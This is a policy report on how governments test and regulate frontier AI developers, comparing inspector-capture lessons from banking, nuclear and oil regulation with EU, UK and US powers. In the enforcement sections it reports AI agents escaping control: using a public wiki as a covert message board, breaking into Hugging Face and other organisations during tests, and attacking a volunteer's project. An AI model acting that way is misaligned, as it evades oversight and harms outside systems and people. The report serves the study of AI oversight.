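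Examiners at the New York Fed were also afraid to contradict their bosses, and managers weakened findings by insisting on consensus. CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) adds that examiners found it demoralising when banks complained about them and senior managers did not back them. Some of the people Beim interviewed blamed a lack of seniority and training. He urged the New York Fed to hire expert examiners who were willing to speak up.

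His report is weaker evidence than the study of alternating examiners because it has no comparison group and relies on interviews held after a disaster, when people were looking for explanations. Examination fees are unlikely to be a cause, since the Federal Reserve didn't charge them, although member banks do elect some of the New York Fed's directors.

Beim does not necessarily contradict Agarwal and colleagues, who found federal examiners stricter than state ones. Federal examiners could be stricter than state examiners and still be too lenient, and the two studies covered different banks. The Federal Reserve members in the alternating system had less than $10 billion in assets, while Beim was concerned with very large banks that had examiners on the premises. Examiners' familiarity with the banks may explain the difference, but so may the banks' size and political influence.

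Reform didn't end the complaints. At a U.S. Senate hearing five years after Beim's report, a speaker cited "troubling reports" from former employees about the teams that examined JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs. The same complaints could arise at any AI company that took in outside evaluators, an arrangement Amodei has proposed.

The most useful part of the report for UK AISI is probably what Beim found inside the New York Fed. A tester who expects directors or ministers to side with a developer may leave out a finding before the developer sees it. Public funding does not prevent this, so an institute also needs managers who defend awkward findings.

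### Nuclear inspectors on site

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) deliberately accepted the risks of familiarity because it wanted inspectors who could see a plant's daily work, which visitors may miss. Each American nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors with an office on the site, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector*.

*NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, traces the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspector programme to a trial in 1974. The commission adopted the programme in 1977 and sent out twenty inspectors the following year. It expanded the programme quickly after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, and by 1981 it had resident inspectors at every operating site.

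The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then had to keep its resident inspectors independent. At first it planned to move them at least every five years. But moving cost an inspector an average of $7,700 more than the government would reimburse, and the commission did not enforce the rule because it feared that many would resign. *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*, a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, describes the problem.

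A 1997 staff paper from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) discussed how to balance inspectors' objectivity against their experience. By then the average inspector had less experience than in the past, and turnover in the programme had risen for four years in a row (NRC (1997)). The NRC's inspection manual limited inspectors' postings to seven years (NRC (2019)). In September 2025 the commissioners approved a ten-year limit because the agency was still struggling to fill the posts, according to NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025).

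Other safeguards have smaller drawbacks. Under the manual the NRC (2026) issued in June, resident inspectors spend at least one week a year inspecting another site "to enhance objectivity". A new inspector normally overlaps with the old one for about three months to learn what the old one knows about the plant.

These rules show what officials feared, but not how often inspectors became too friendly with a plant's staff. They do show that a regulator can let inspectors work very close to a plant's staff if it controls other ties. Plant operators even pay for most of the commission's work through fees required by law, but they cannot choose their inspectors, withhold fees after a bad report or refuse entry. This suggests that a company's control over its supervisor does more harm than the company paying for the supervision.

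An AI institute could adopt the easier safeguards by having testers who usually work with one developer spend time on another's models, and by having outgoing and incoming staff overlap. A strict limit on postings would be harder to keep. The commission raised its own limit when it couldn't find enough people, and AI institutes compete for staff with much richer employers.

### Agencies that promote and police

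The trial of resident inspectors began under the Atomic Energy Commission, which had a more basic conflict of interest. In 1954 Congress had made it responsible for both encouraging civilian nuclear power and keeping it safe. Critics argued that an agency that wanted more reactors would hesitate to publicise doubts about them. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, gave safety regulation to the new NRC and moved research and development to another agency.

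The government moved inspectors closer to the plants at about the same time as it took away the regulator's job of promoting the plants. It treated having one agency both regulate and promote as a greater danger than daily contact between inspectors and plants.

After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, concluded that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC despite the split. Many of the same people had moved to the new agency, and they may have kept their old habits.

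The Minerals Management Service had a similar conflict over offshore oil. It leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and inspected the rigs. More drilling brought in more money, while strict safety enforcement could slow it down. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill. Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, ordered the agency to be broken up the next month. By October 2011 separate offices were responsible for leasing, safety and revenue.

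This case is poor evidence about the effect of the double mandate alone, because the agency had other problems. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that staff in the revenue programme had taken gifts from oil companies and socialised with them. A second investigation, published in 2010, found that inspectors in Louisiana had also accepted gifts, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there. Splitting the agency dealt with the conflict between revenue and safety, but gifts and job offers needed separate rules. The new offices also stayed in the same department, so one secretary was still responsible for both drilling and safety.

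AI institutes have a milder version of this conflict. CAISI tests American models and also defends American companies against burdensome foreign rules, while UK AISI now shares a department with officials who promote the use of AI. The Interior Department's experience suggests that a separate office offers limited protection if one minister is in charge of both jobs. The protection would be stronger if the testers could publish without that minister's approval.

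### How far the comparisons apply to AI

Gujarat's regulator had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms to match at random, while the American and British institutes deal mainly with about five developers. Random assignment would mean little when one national institute tests all of them, and a government could learn little from a similar experiment with so few companies. Rotation is also harder, because a tester who moves away from one company's models soon returns to them or loses knowledge that few others have.

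Auditors in Gujarat also had an agreed limit, 150 milligrams of airborne particles per cubic metre, and engineers could repeat the measurement without the plant's guidance. AI testers have no agreed limit for most dangers, and they rely on developers for much of the evidence on new risks. An AI institute would therefore lose more knowledge by breaking off contact than the auditors did, because the auditors could do their job in a few days a year.

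Leniency is also harder to detect without an agreed limit. In the bank study, the gap between examiners was widest where they had to use the most judgement. Most conclusions about whether an AI model is safe enough involve at least as much judgement, and there is often no second tester whose conclusions can be compared with the first's.

The largest difference between these supervisors and most AI institutes is that the institutes have no regulatory powers they could use too leniently. A lenient bank examiner gives a bank a better rating than it deserves, and a lenient nuclear inspector fails to report a violation that the commission could punish. Companies have less to gain from influencing an institute that makes no such decisions, so the danger of capture may be smaller for a body that only gives advice than it was for the regulators in these studies.

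An institute's lack of powers also limits what its honest reports can achieve. In Gujarat, plants cleaned up when accurate reports reached a regulator that could cut off their electricity, and the plants with the least to fear from the regulator changed very little. UK AISI's findings have led developers to repair flaws without such a threat, but mostly when the repair also served the company's interest. Giving an institute power over releases would make its findings harder to ignore, but it would also give developers a much stronger reason to influence the people who write them.

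## What powers over developers do governments have or plan?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its powers range from requesting documents to taking a model off the European market. Britain and the United States have proposals and voluntary pledges, but neither country gives its AI institute a legal right to test a model.

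### The European Union's four powers

Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had duties since August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. They must write technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, try to break their protections, reduce serious risks, secure the models against attackers and report serious incidents, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). They must address dangers including chemical and biological incidents, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

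The Commission enforces these duties through four articles of the Act.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | It must give its reasons and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | The information was insufficient, or there may be a systemic risk to the EU |
| 93 | Require a company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The step must be necessary and appropriate |
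| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company acted intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to reply |

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told reporters in November that requests for information always come first, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before the Commission sends it a request. The company must answer the request and is responsible for errors even if its lawyers wrote the reply.

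If the company's answers don't settle whether it is complying, the AI Office can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the Office test a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. An alert from the Commission's panel of independent scientists can trigger such a test. The Office therefore doesn't need to suspect a company of breaking the law before testing its model, but it must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

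### How much access the Commission can demand

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of binding procedural rules that the European Commission adopted on 20 July, specifies what testers can ask to see. The Commission can ask for source code, for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves) and for access to the computers that run the model. It can also ask for every level of access that the company gives its own employees.

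The company must not impose technical or other limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation. The Commission can specify how fast the system has to respond and how much work it has to handle, so a company couldn't supply a version too slow to test. The American agreements let the developer decide whether to supply a version without safeguards. The European rules don't mention such versions, but they would probably bar a company from refusing to switch off a filter. Testers who hold a model's weights can often remove its safeguards themselves.

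The Commission can also make a company stop recording what the testers do. A developer that reads every test question learns what the government is worried about and could train its next model to do well on those questions.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. When it checks their independence, it has to consider shared ownership, staff and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Developers can object in writing if an expert falls short of the criteria, but they don't choose the expert, whereas the plants in Gujarat chose their own auditors. However, the firms with the most experience of testing frontier models usually got it by working for frontier developers. For example, Irregular ran the evaluations in which Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, so the Commission would have to consider its contract for that work before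 appointing it.

These rules give the Commission a firmer claim to access than any published agreement gives UK AISI or CAISI, but they do not set up routine pre-deployment testing. The Commission must request access to each model separately, and the procedure does not require companies to hand over new models automatically before launch. Virkkunen says the Act instead makes developers do the testing, with help from external experts for the most capable models.

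### Orders, promises and fines

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to reduce a risk if an evaluation of its model raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also restrict sales of the model, have it withdrawn or order a recall.

The company may offer its own remedy during the structured dialogue, and the Commission can then make that commitment legally binding and close the case. This part of the Act combines partnership with supervision, because the company, which knows the model best, designs the fix, and the Commission can punish it for not carrying the fix out. Google's voluntary commitments from Seoul had no such legal backing.

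The Commission can also order interim measures before it finishes an investigation, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and, at first sight, a breach of the Act. This power is in the implementing regulation but not in Article 93, so a company whose launch is at risk might well challenge it in court.

The last power is to fine developers, on grounds that include breaking the rules, giving false or incomplete information, ignoring a required measure and refusing access to a model (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). A company that blocks an evaluation can therefore be fined even if its model is harmless, as a lawyer also points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

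The European Commission's *Article 101* limits fines to 3% of a company's turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million. If a developer's sales grew from €10 billion last year to €30 billion this year, the largest possible fine would be €300 million, or 1% of its current sales. A company racing its rivals might accept that fine, so the threat of losing the European market probably matters more.

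A fine would also take time. The company gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages, and can ask to see the file. The Commission has five years from the offence to impose the fine. Its investigative steps restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, or longer if the case goes to court. These are reasonable protections for the accused, but they make a fine too slow to stop a dangerous release next week. The Commission would need interim measures for that.

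### Cooperation with a threat behind it

The AI Office still does much of its work by agreement. In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts wrote, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show it meets its legal duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral have signed, Arab48 reports. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way.

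Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in Europe, describes supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative" (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Some of that cooperation continued after the new powers took effect. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said the Commission did not send its first formal requests to every developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them.

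This gives companies a good reason to talk to the AI Office early. But the companies closest to the office may then face fewer formal questions, and familiarity could begin to soften enforcement in this way. The evidence so far is against this, because OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the code, soon received formal requests too.

Of the AI Office's 140 staff, 40 worked on AI safety before enforcement began, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, while UK AISI reports more than 100 technical staff. The Commission has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also helps. The right to inspect a model's weights is useful only to people with the expertise to do it, and Britain may still have more of that expertise despite having fewer rights.

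### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler and 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on sale. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office.

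The Commission then turned its attention to the largest developers after an incident at OpenAI. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when it had arrived. The date matters because the Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's management had reportedly known for weeks (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control and reminded them that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

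The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). This is the clearest example so far of a regulator using legal powers after voluntary cooperation fell short. In the same position, UK AISI could only have made another voluntary request.

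On 6 November the office sent further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and whether any had affected Europe. Virkkunen said that companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Companies can't report what they don't know, so the Commission also needs developers to monitor their agents properly.

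OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

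### Does the Act reach inside the laboratory?

The investigation may depend on the Act's exemption for certain research and development done before a model goes on the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the three other organisations were taking part in tests. According to Constantin, lawyers told reporters that the exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority.

The Commission has a reasonable case that the rules cover internal research. Article 55 obliges developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks from developing them as well as from selling them, as KultureGeek points out. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Virkkunen has also insisted that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

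Much depends on which models were involved. A company clearly has duties for a model it sells in Europe, and an accident with that model in its laboratory is evidence of how well it manages the risks. The argument is weaker for a model that nobody outside the company has used. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office has its greatest powers over models that customers can already examine. It would have little power over the ones companies use internally for months, which worried UK AISI's directors in their November letter. The Commission's scientists also considered the question urgent. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* records a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents and AI systems that improve themselves.

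### The access disputes under European rules

Before August, the Commission could only ask Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, and it spent months doing so until June 2026, according to Stan. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, which by 10 September was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With its present powers, the Commission could have set a deadline in the spring and fined Anthropic for missing it, provided that the model counted as being on the European market. A model that only selected organisations can use may not meet that condition, and in September the Commission would not say which versions were available in the EU.

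Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published no safety documents for it for weeks. The AI Office could not have demanded them then, because the EU AI Act's duties for such models had not begun. The Act also gives models released before that date extra time to comply. A similar model released today would not get that extra time.

The Commission probably could not have dealt with Mythos 5.1 or the American export order of June 2026, for the same reasons that a British law could not have. The EU's powers work best when a company wants European customers and its own government has no objection.

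### Britain's promised bill

Labour won the 2024 general election after promising binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, Britain has no such law. The Guardian reported in September 2026 that work on compulsory testing before release had lapsed. That month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill.

In July, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. eWeek noted that any such law would face the practical difficulty of defining what testers are entitled to test. A model that only answers questions differs from an agent with tools, passwords and an internet connection. If a law covered only the model, a developer could comply in full and testers might never see the kind of behaviour that Mythos 5 showed in UK AISI's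 laboratory.

In October, after several incidents in which agents had broken into outside systems, Narayan said the government would look at stronger legal protections and at how companies could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. It might do this through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, and he told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

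Nuala Polo, who leads UK policy work at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, pointed out that ministers had promised only to consider, explore or look at measures. She found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Even the reporting duty might apply only to the operators of essential services that fall victim to an incident.

Polo's last point is the most damaging. The bill toughens security rules for services such as health, energy and water, covers data centres and companies that manage IT for others, and requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. The volunteer whose project Mythos 5 attacked in July ran no essential service, so requiring essential services to report attacks would not have produced a report. A hospital that had to report an attack might not know that an AI agent was responsible. The developer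 would have a better chance of finding out because it would have records of what its agents had done.

A duty on developers to report incidents to the government would fill that gap, and it would be simpler to write than a law on testing. If Parliament had made the duty cover incidents abroad, OpenAI would have had to tell the British government about the Hugging Face attack. But the duty would not have given UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1.

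### Burnham's four guardrails

On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that people must keep control of AI. He proposed four guardrails for governments to agree on, which 10 Downing Street set out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
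- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The EU already imposes legal duties on the largest developers that resemble the second and third of these measures, though it does not require developers to tell the public about every incident. Burnham chose to seek international agreement on these measures. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027 and wants members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. UK AISI is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

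An international agreement could cover the American government's conduct, which a British statute can't. The White House was behind the most serious recent threat to UK AISI's access, so an American promise to let independent experts examine frontier models would bear directly on that problem. But President Trump would have to agree, and his administration has resisted mandatory rules at home. An agreement he would sign might add little to the companies' existing promises. Negotiations could also give British ministers a reason to delay a domestic law until the summit, due in Manchester in November 2027.

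Burnham took some steps that don't need other countries' agreement. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and his government's Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, using AI in cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Downing Street did not say how much of that was for testing. The committee is meant both to realise the opportunities of AI and to manage it safely, the same kind of double mandate that caused trouble at the American agencies for nuclear power and offshore oil.

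The political conditions for a law have improved. AI was a side issue until a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which the government suspects AI tools made possible, and the letter from UK AISI's directors led Burnham to promise to handle it personally. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites commentators who think the shift is genuine but late, and warns that his timetable could still change. His first proposals would still let companies refuse a test.

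### American proposals

The US government used export controls to stop two models in June 2026, but it has no comparable power to make a developer submit a model to CAISI. Trump's executive order that month kept testing voluntary.

Jay Obernolte's proposal to make CAISI a permanent part of NIST would give the institute a basis in statute but no power over developers. CAISI would still have to ask developers for their models, and the proposal would not have changed any of the disputes over access.

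In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed going much further. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and require developers of the most advanced systems to take part before deployment. The law could force developers to give the American government access for reviews that are now voluntary.

The effect on Britain could be less welcome, because American agencies would have a legal right of access to every new American model and UK AISI would still have none. A company could then truthfully tell the institute that it had to finish the American tests first. The queue the White House informally requested in September 2026 might become permanent, even if no official intended to shut Britain out. An American law could avoid this by allowing trusted foreign institutes to test at the same time.

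On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord, another voluntary arrangement. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Auditors could discover that a company had ignored its own safety rules, and a board committee would find it hard to claim later that it hadn't been told. But a company could leave the accord without breaking the law, and the accord deals more with how companies govern themselves than with whether government testers get access to a model. It would not have given UK AISI a right of access to Mythos 5.1 even if it had been in force a month earlier.

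### The demand for binding standards

In a letter dated 16 September, two weeks before the accord, 20 organisations and five individuals asked the Senate for federal standards that companies must obey, arguing that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute.

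They asked that the government, not the companies, set the standards, that independent audits be mandatory, and that Congress leave states free to adopt stricter rules.

The letter is a list of minimum demands, so it doesn't explain who would perform the audits, how auditors would get access to a model or which agency would punish a refusal. An audit's value depends on those details, as Gujarat's experience shows. The signatories ask for independent audits, and a good bill would have to specify who chooses, pays and checks the auditors.

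Their proposal is strongest on unreleased models. They want more examination before companies deploy models "both internally and externally", and evaluations of AI development as well as finished systems. Congress could require this without the dispute over research that the Commission faces, because it would be writing a new law and most of the laboratories are in the United States. An American inspector with that legal right could have examined the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack while they were running.

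Binding standards might also have allowed a less drastic response in the June dispute. An agency with a power like the Commission's could have ordered Anthropic to fix the reported jailbreak by a deadline, without cutting off foreign users. But officials could still have used export controls, and might have done so if they were in a hurry.

### State audit laws

Illinois and California have passed laws on auditing AI developers without waiting for Congress. State law matters because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters in California, which can therefore take them to court and fine them more easily than the UK or the EU can. Several states are also investigating the summer's incidents, according to Virkkunen.

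An audit under state law would be most useful for checking whether a company follows the safety procedures it has published. A state auditor could report that Anthropic had skipped a step before releasing Mythos 5.1, but could not make the company send the model to UK AISI. The auditor would also lack the secret knowledge about weapons that national testers have. States have no power over federal export controls or a request from the White House.

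Congress could still override the states, which is why the coalition asked senators not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Developers reasonably object to having to satisfy many different audits. One demanding federal audit would solve that problem and cover companies in every state. If Congress replaced the state laws with only voluntary commitments, auditors could no longer check companies against the legal duties those laws now impose.

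## Should the body that tests models also regulate their developers?

If Parliament gave Britain powers like the European Commission's, it would also have to decide who should use them. UK AISI has the testers, but ministers founded it as a body that does not regulate. *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report of 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of powers to demand access to models and to stop a release.

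The committee wants government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, informed by research institutions. Testers can measure how often a model breaks into a network, but whether the public should accept that risk is a political question. This is a reason to separate testing from regulation, though the committee allowed for several ways of doing so.

### A finding two weeks before launch

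An invented case makes the proposals easier to compare. An American developer plans to launch a model in Britain and the United States on 15 March. On 1 March testers find that, with its filters off, the model breaks into a simulated hospital network in three of ten runs. It also takes them only six hours to find a way past the filters. The developer's engineers think they could fix the filters in a month, but a rival is about to launch a similar model.

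If UK AISI found this today, it would tell the developer and could tell ministers. The developer would decide whether to launch on time. The institute could publish a warning, but there is no public rule on when it should, and publishing the details would help criminals. Ministers could warn hospitals or call the company's chief executive.

### A technical institute with its own statute

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) proposes the smallest change. The position paper, written after consultation with industry, academics and civil society, recommends that Parliament pass a law making UK AISI an independent body with operational freedom and limited political control, but no regulatory powers. It argues that people respect AISI for its technical expertise, and that regulating would undermine its trusted position and its productive relationship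 with industry.

The think tank's model is the National Data Guardian, an official who issues guidance on health data and is legally independent of the health department, while another body enforces the law. It also pointed out that an earlier government had promised to make the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation independent and never did, which it believes made the centre less effective. A statute for UK AISI might have made it harder for Peter Kyle to drop the institute's work on bias by press release in 2025.

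In the invented case, the think tank's proposed mandate would let the institute share relevant information with hospitals' regulators and the public, within limits that protect trade secrets. The institute still couldn't delay the launch. The proposed law would make companies' existing safety commitments binding, so the developer might break the law by launching if it had promised to hold back such a model, but someone would have to enforce that promise within two weeks.

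The Tony Blair Institute accepted that Britain might eventually need a new regulator, and recorded a debate over whether to create one soon or wait for a later bill, perhaps with ministers holding interim powers. A minister with those powers could delay the launch; otherwise the developer could go ahead on 15 March and argue about its commitments afterwards.

The paper dates from September 2024, when the think tank judged that frontier models' risks to national security were too limited to justify restrictive rules. Models have since completed simulated attacks on whole company networks, so that part of its case is much weaker, but its argument about trust doesn't depend on how dangerous the models are.

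### One body that tests and licenses

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, would turn UK AISI into the regulator. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes three licences:

- a training licence for models that need more than 10^25 operations, with a plan for reducing risks and shutting the system down;
- a compute licence for data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second, whose operators would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are;
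- an application licence for companies that build on a licensed model, with automatic approval if they do not significantly increase its abilities.

An AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut down a model. The regulator would also enforce bans on certain abilities, even in models below the thresholds.

In the invented case, the regulator would learn of the danger immediately because its own staff ran the test. It would already have the developer's shutdown plan from the training licence. The board could stop the British launch before 15 March, and the regulator would presumably announce the order. The developer could then repair the filters, challenge the order in court or launch only in America.

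This links findings to action most clearly, but the licences would reach much further than the case for them requires. A data centre running constantly at the compute threshold would need 10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or more than three years, to train a model at the training threshold. The compute licence would therefore cover many operators who could not realistically train a frontier model alone. It might catch a developer who spread the work over many sites, but it would also create more paperwork for everyone else.

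ControlAI would also ban AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. Leading developers already use them for this, and American companies would probably not stop to satisfy a British regulator. The group's plan for independence is also out of date, because it would put the regulator under a department that no longer exists. A regulator in the Cabinet Office, next to officials who promote AI, would need stronger protection from ministers.

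### A dedicated regulator

The Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated regulator in a report on 13 July, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The regulator would be able to compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when harm is identified. The researchers praised UK AISI's technical capacity but found that it was disconnected from regulatory action, which left a gap between identifying risks and preventing them.

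In the invented case, a power to set conditions would work better than a power only to ban. The regulator could let the developer launch to vetted customers on 15 March and require stronger filters before a general release. It could publish those conditions without describing the flaw. The developer would lose some sales but keep its launch date.

Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, also proposed a regulator for the most advanced AI development. It would be flexible and work from principles, as Anderljung had already recommended in the 2024 chapter with Schuett, so it could act without a rule about hospital networks. That flexibility would leave a developer uncertain, two weeks before a launch, about what the regulator required.

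In a later essay, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie calls for such a regulator to be separate from UK AISI, with strict limits on the information that passes between them. The regulator would enforce the commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, including testing before release and being open with government about the results. He compares UK AISI to a fire alarm and argues that Britain now also needs protection from the dangers it detects.

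In the invented case, if strict limits on information stop UK AISI from passing on its finding, the regulator can't act on it. The law could solve this by requiring the developer to report any serious finding within, say, two days of hearing about it. The institute would keep the developer's confidence, and the regulator would still know by 3 March. A developer that didn't report would be penalised for that failure, which is easier to prove than negligence about the model itself.

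No British regulator could stop the developer from launching in America. Criminals could then use the American version to attack a British hospital, so a delay in Britain would do little to protect patients. Ritchie accepts that some dangers cross borders, but argues that national rules still work against local harms, such as a chatbot that children can draw into sexual conversations, and that they give Britain something to bargain with.

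Developers might also withhold models from Britain. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. Britain never had to wait for the model that led an index of AI capabilities at the time. Britain has no frontier AI law to explain its 7%, so the gap between the two figures is a better guide to how regulation might affect releases than the 11% alone. Other differences between the markets may explain part of that gap.

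### Evaluators inside the company

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei proposed that each frontier developer start by giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic adopted the plan on its own and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

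The first full arrangement began in October, when Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, office space, company computers and access to internal tools. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. This is a large change from METR's early work with developers. METR staff wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should say METR had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because confidentiality agreements covered the work, METR's access was inadequate and nobody formally expected the results to affect release decisions.

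Control over the evaluators is split:

- Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which experts told Reuters was a concern.
- METR probably pays its own team, since Anthropic's conditions rule out financial dependence on the company. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.
- METR presumably directs the team's work, but binding agreements with Anthropic limit what it can see and disclose. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

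Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can demand that METR remove information in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish, though the company said it would consider changing this.

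If the developer in the invented case had a similar arrangement, the evaluators might learn of the weak filters well before 1 March, because they could follow the company's internal work. They could publish their assessment of the risk but could not delay the launch. Timing would matter, because a report published on 20 March would be consistent with the no-veto promise but too late to warn anyone before the launch. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked developers to accept timely publication, private interviews with staff and openness about limits on access. If the evaluators were on the lowest tier and the finding concerned biological weapons, the public might never hear of it.

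The developer could fix the filters, launch anyway and dispute the findings, or end the arrangement later. Ending it would attract attention, which gives the evaluators some protection, but they would have no legal right to continue.

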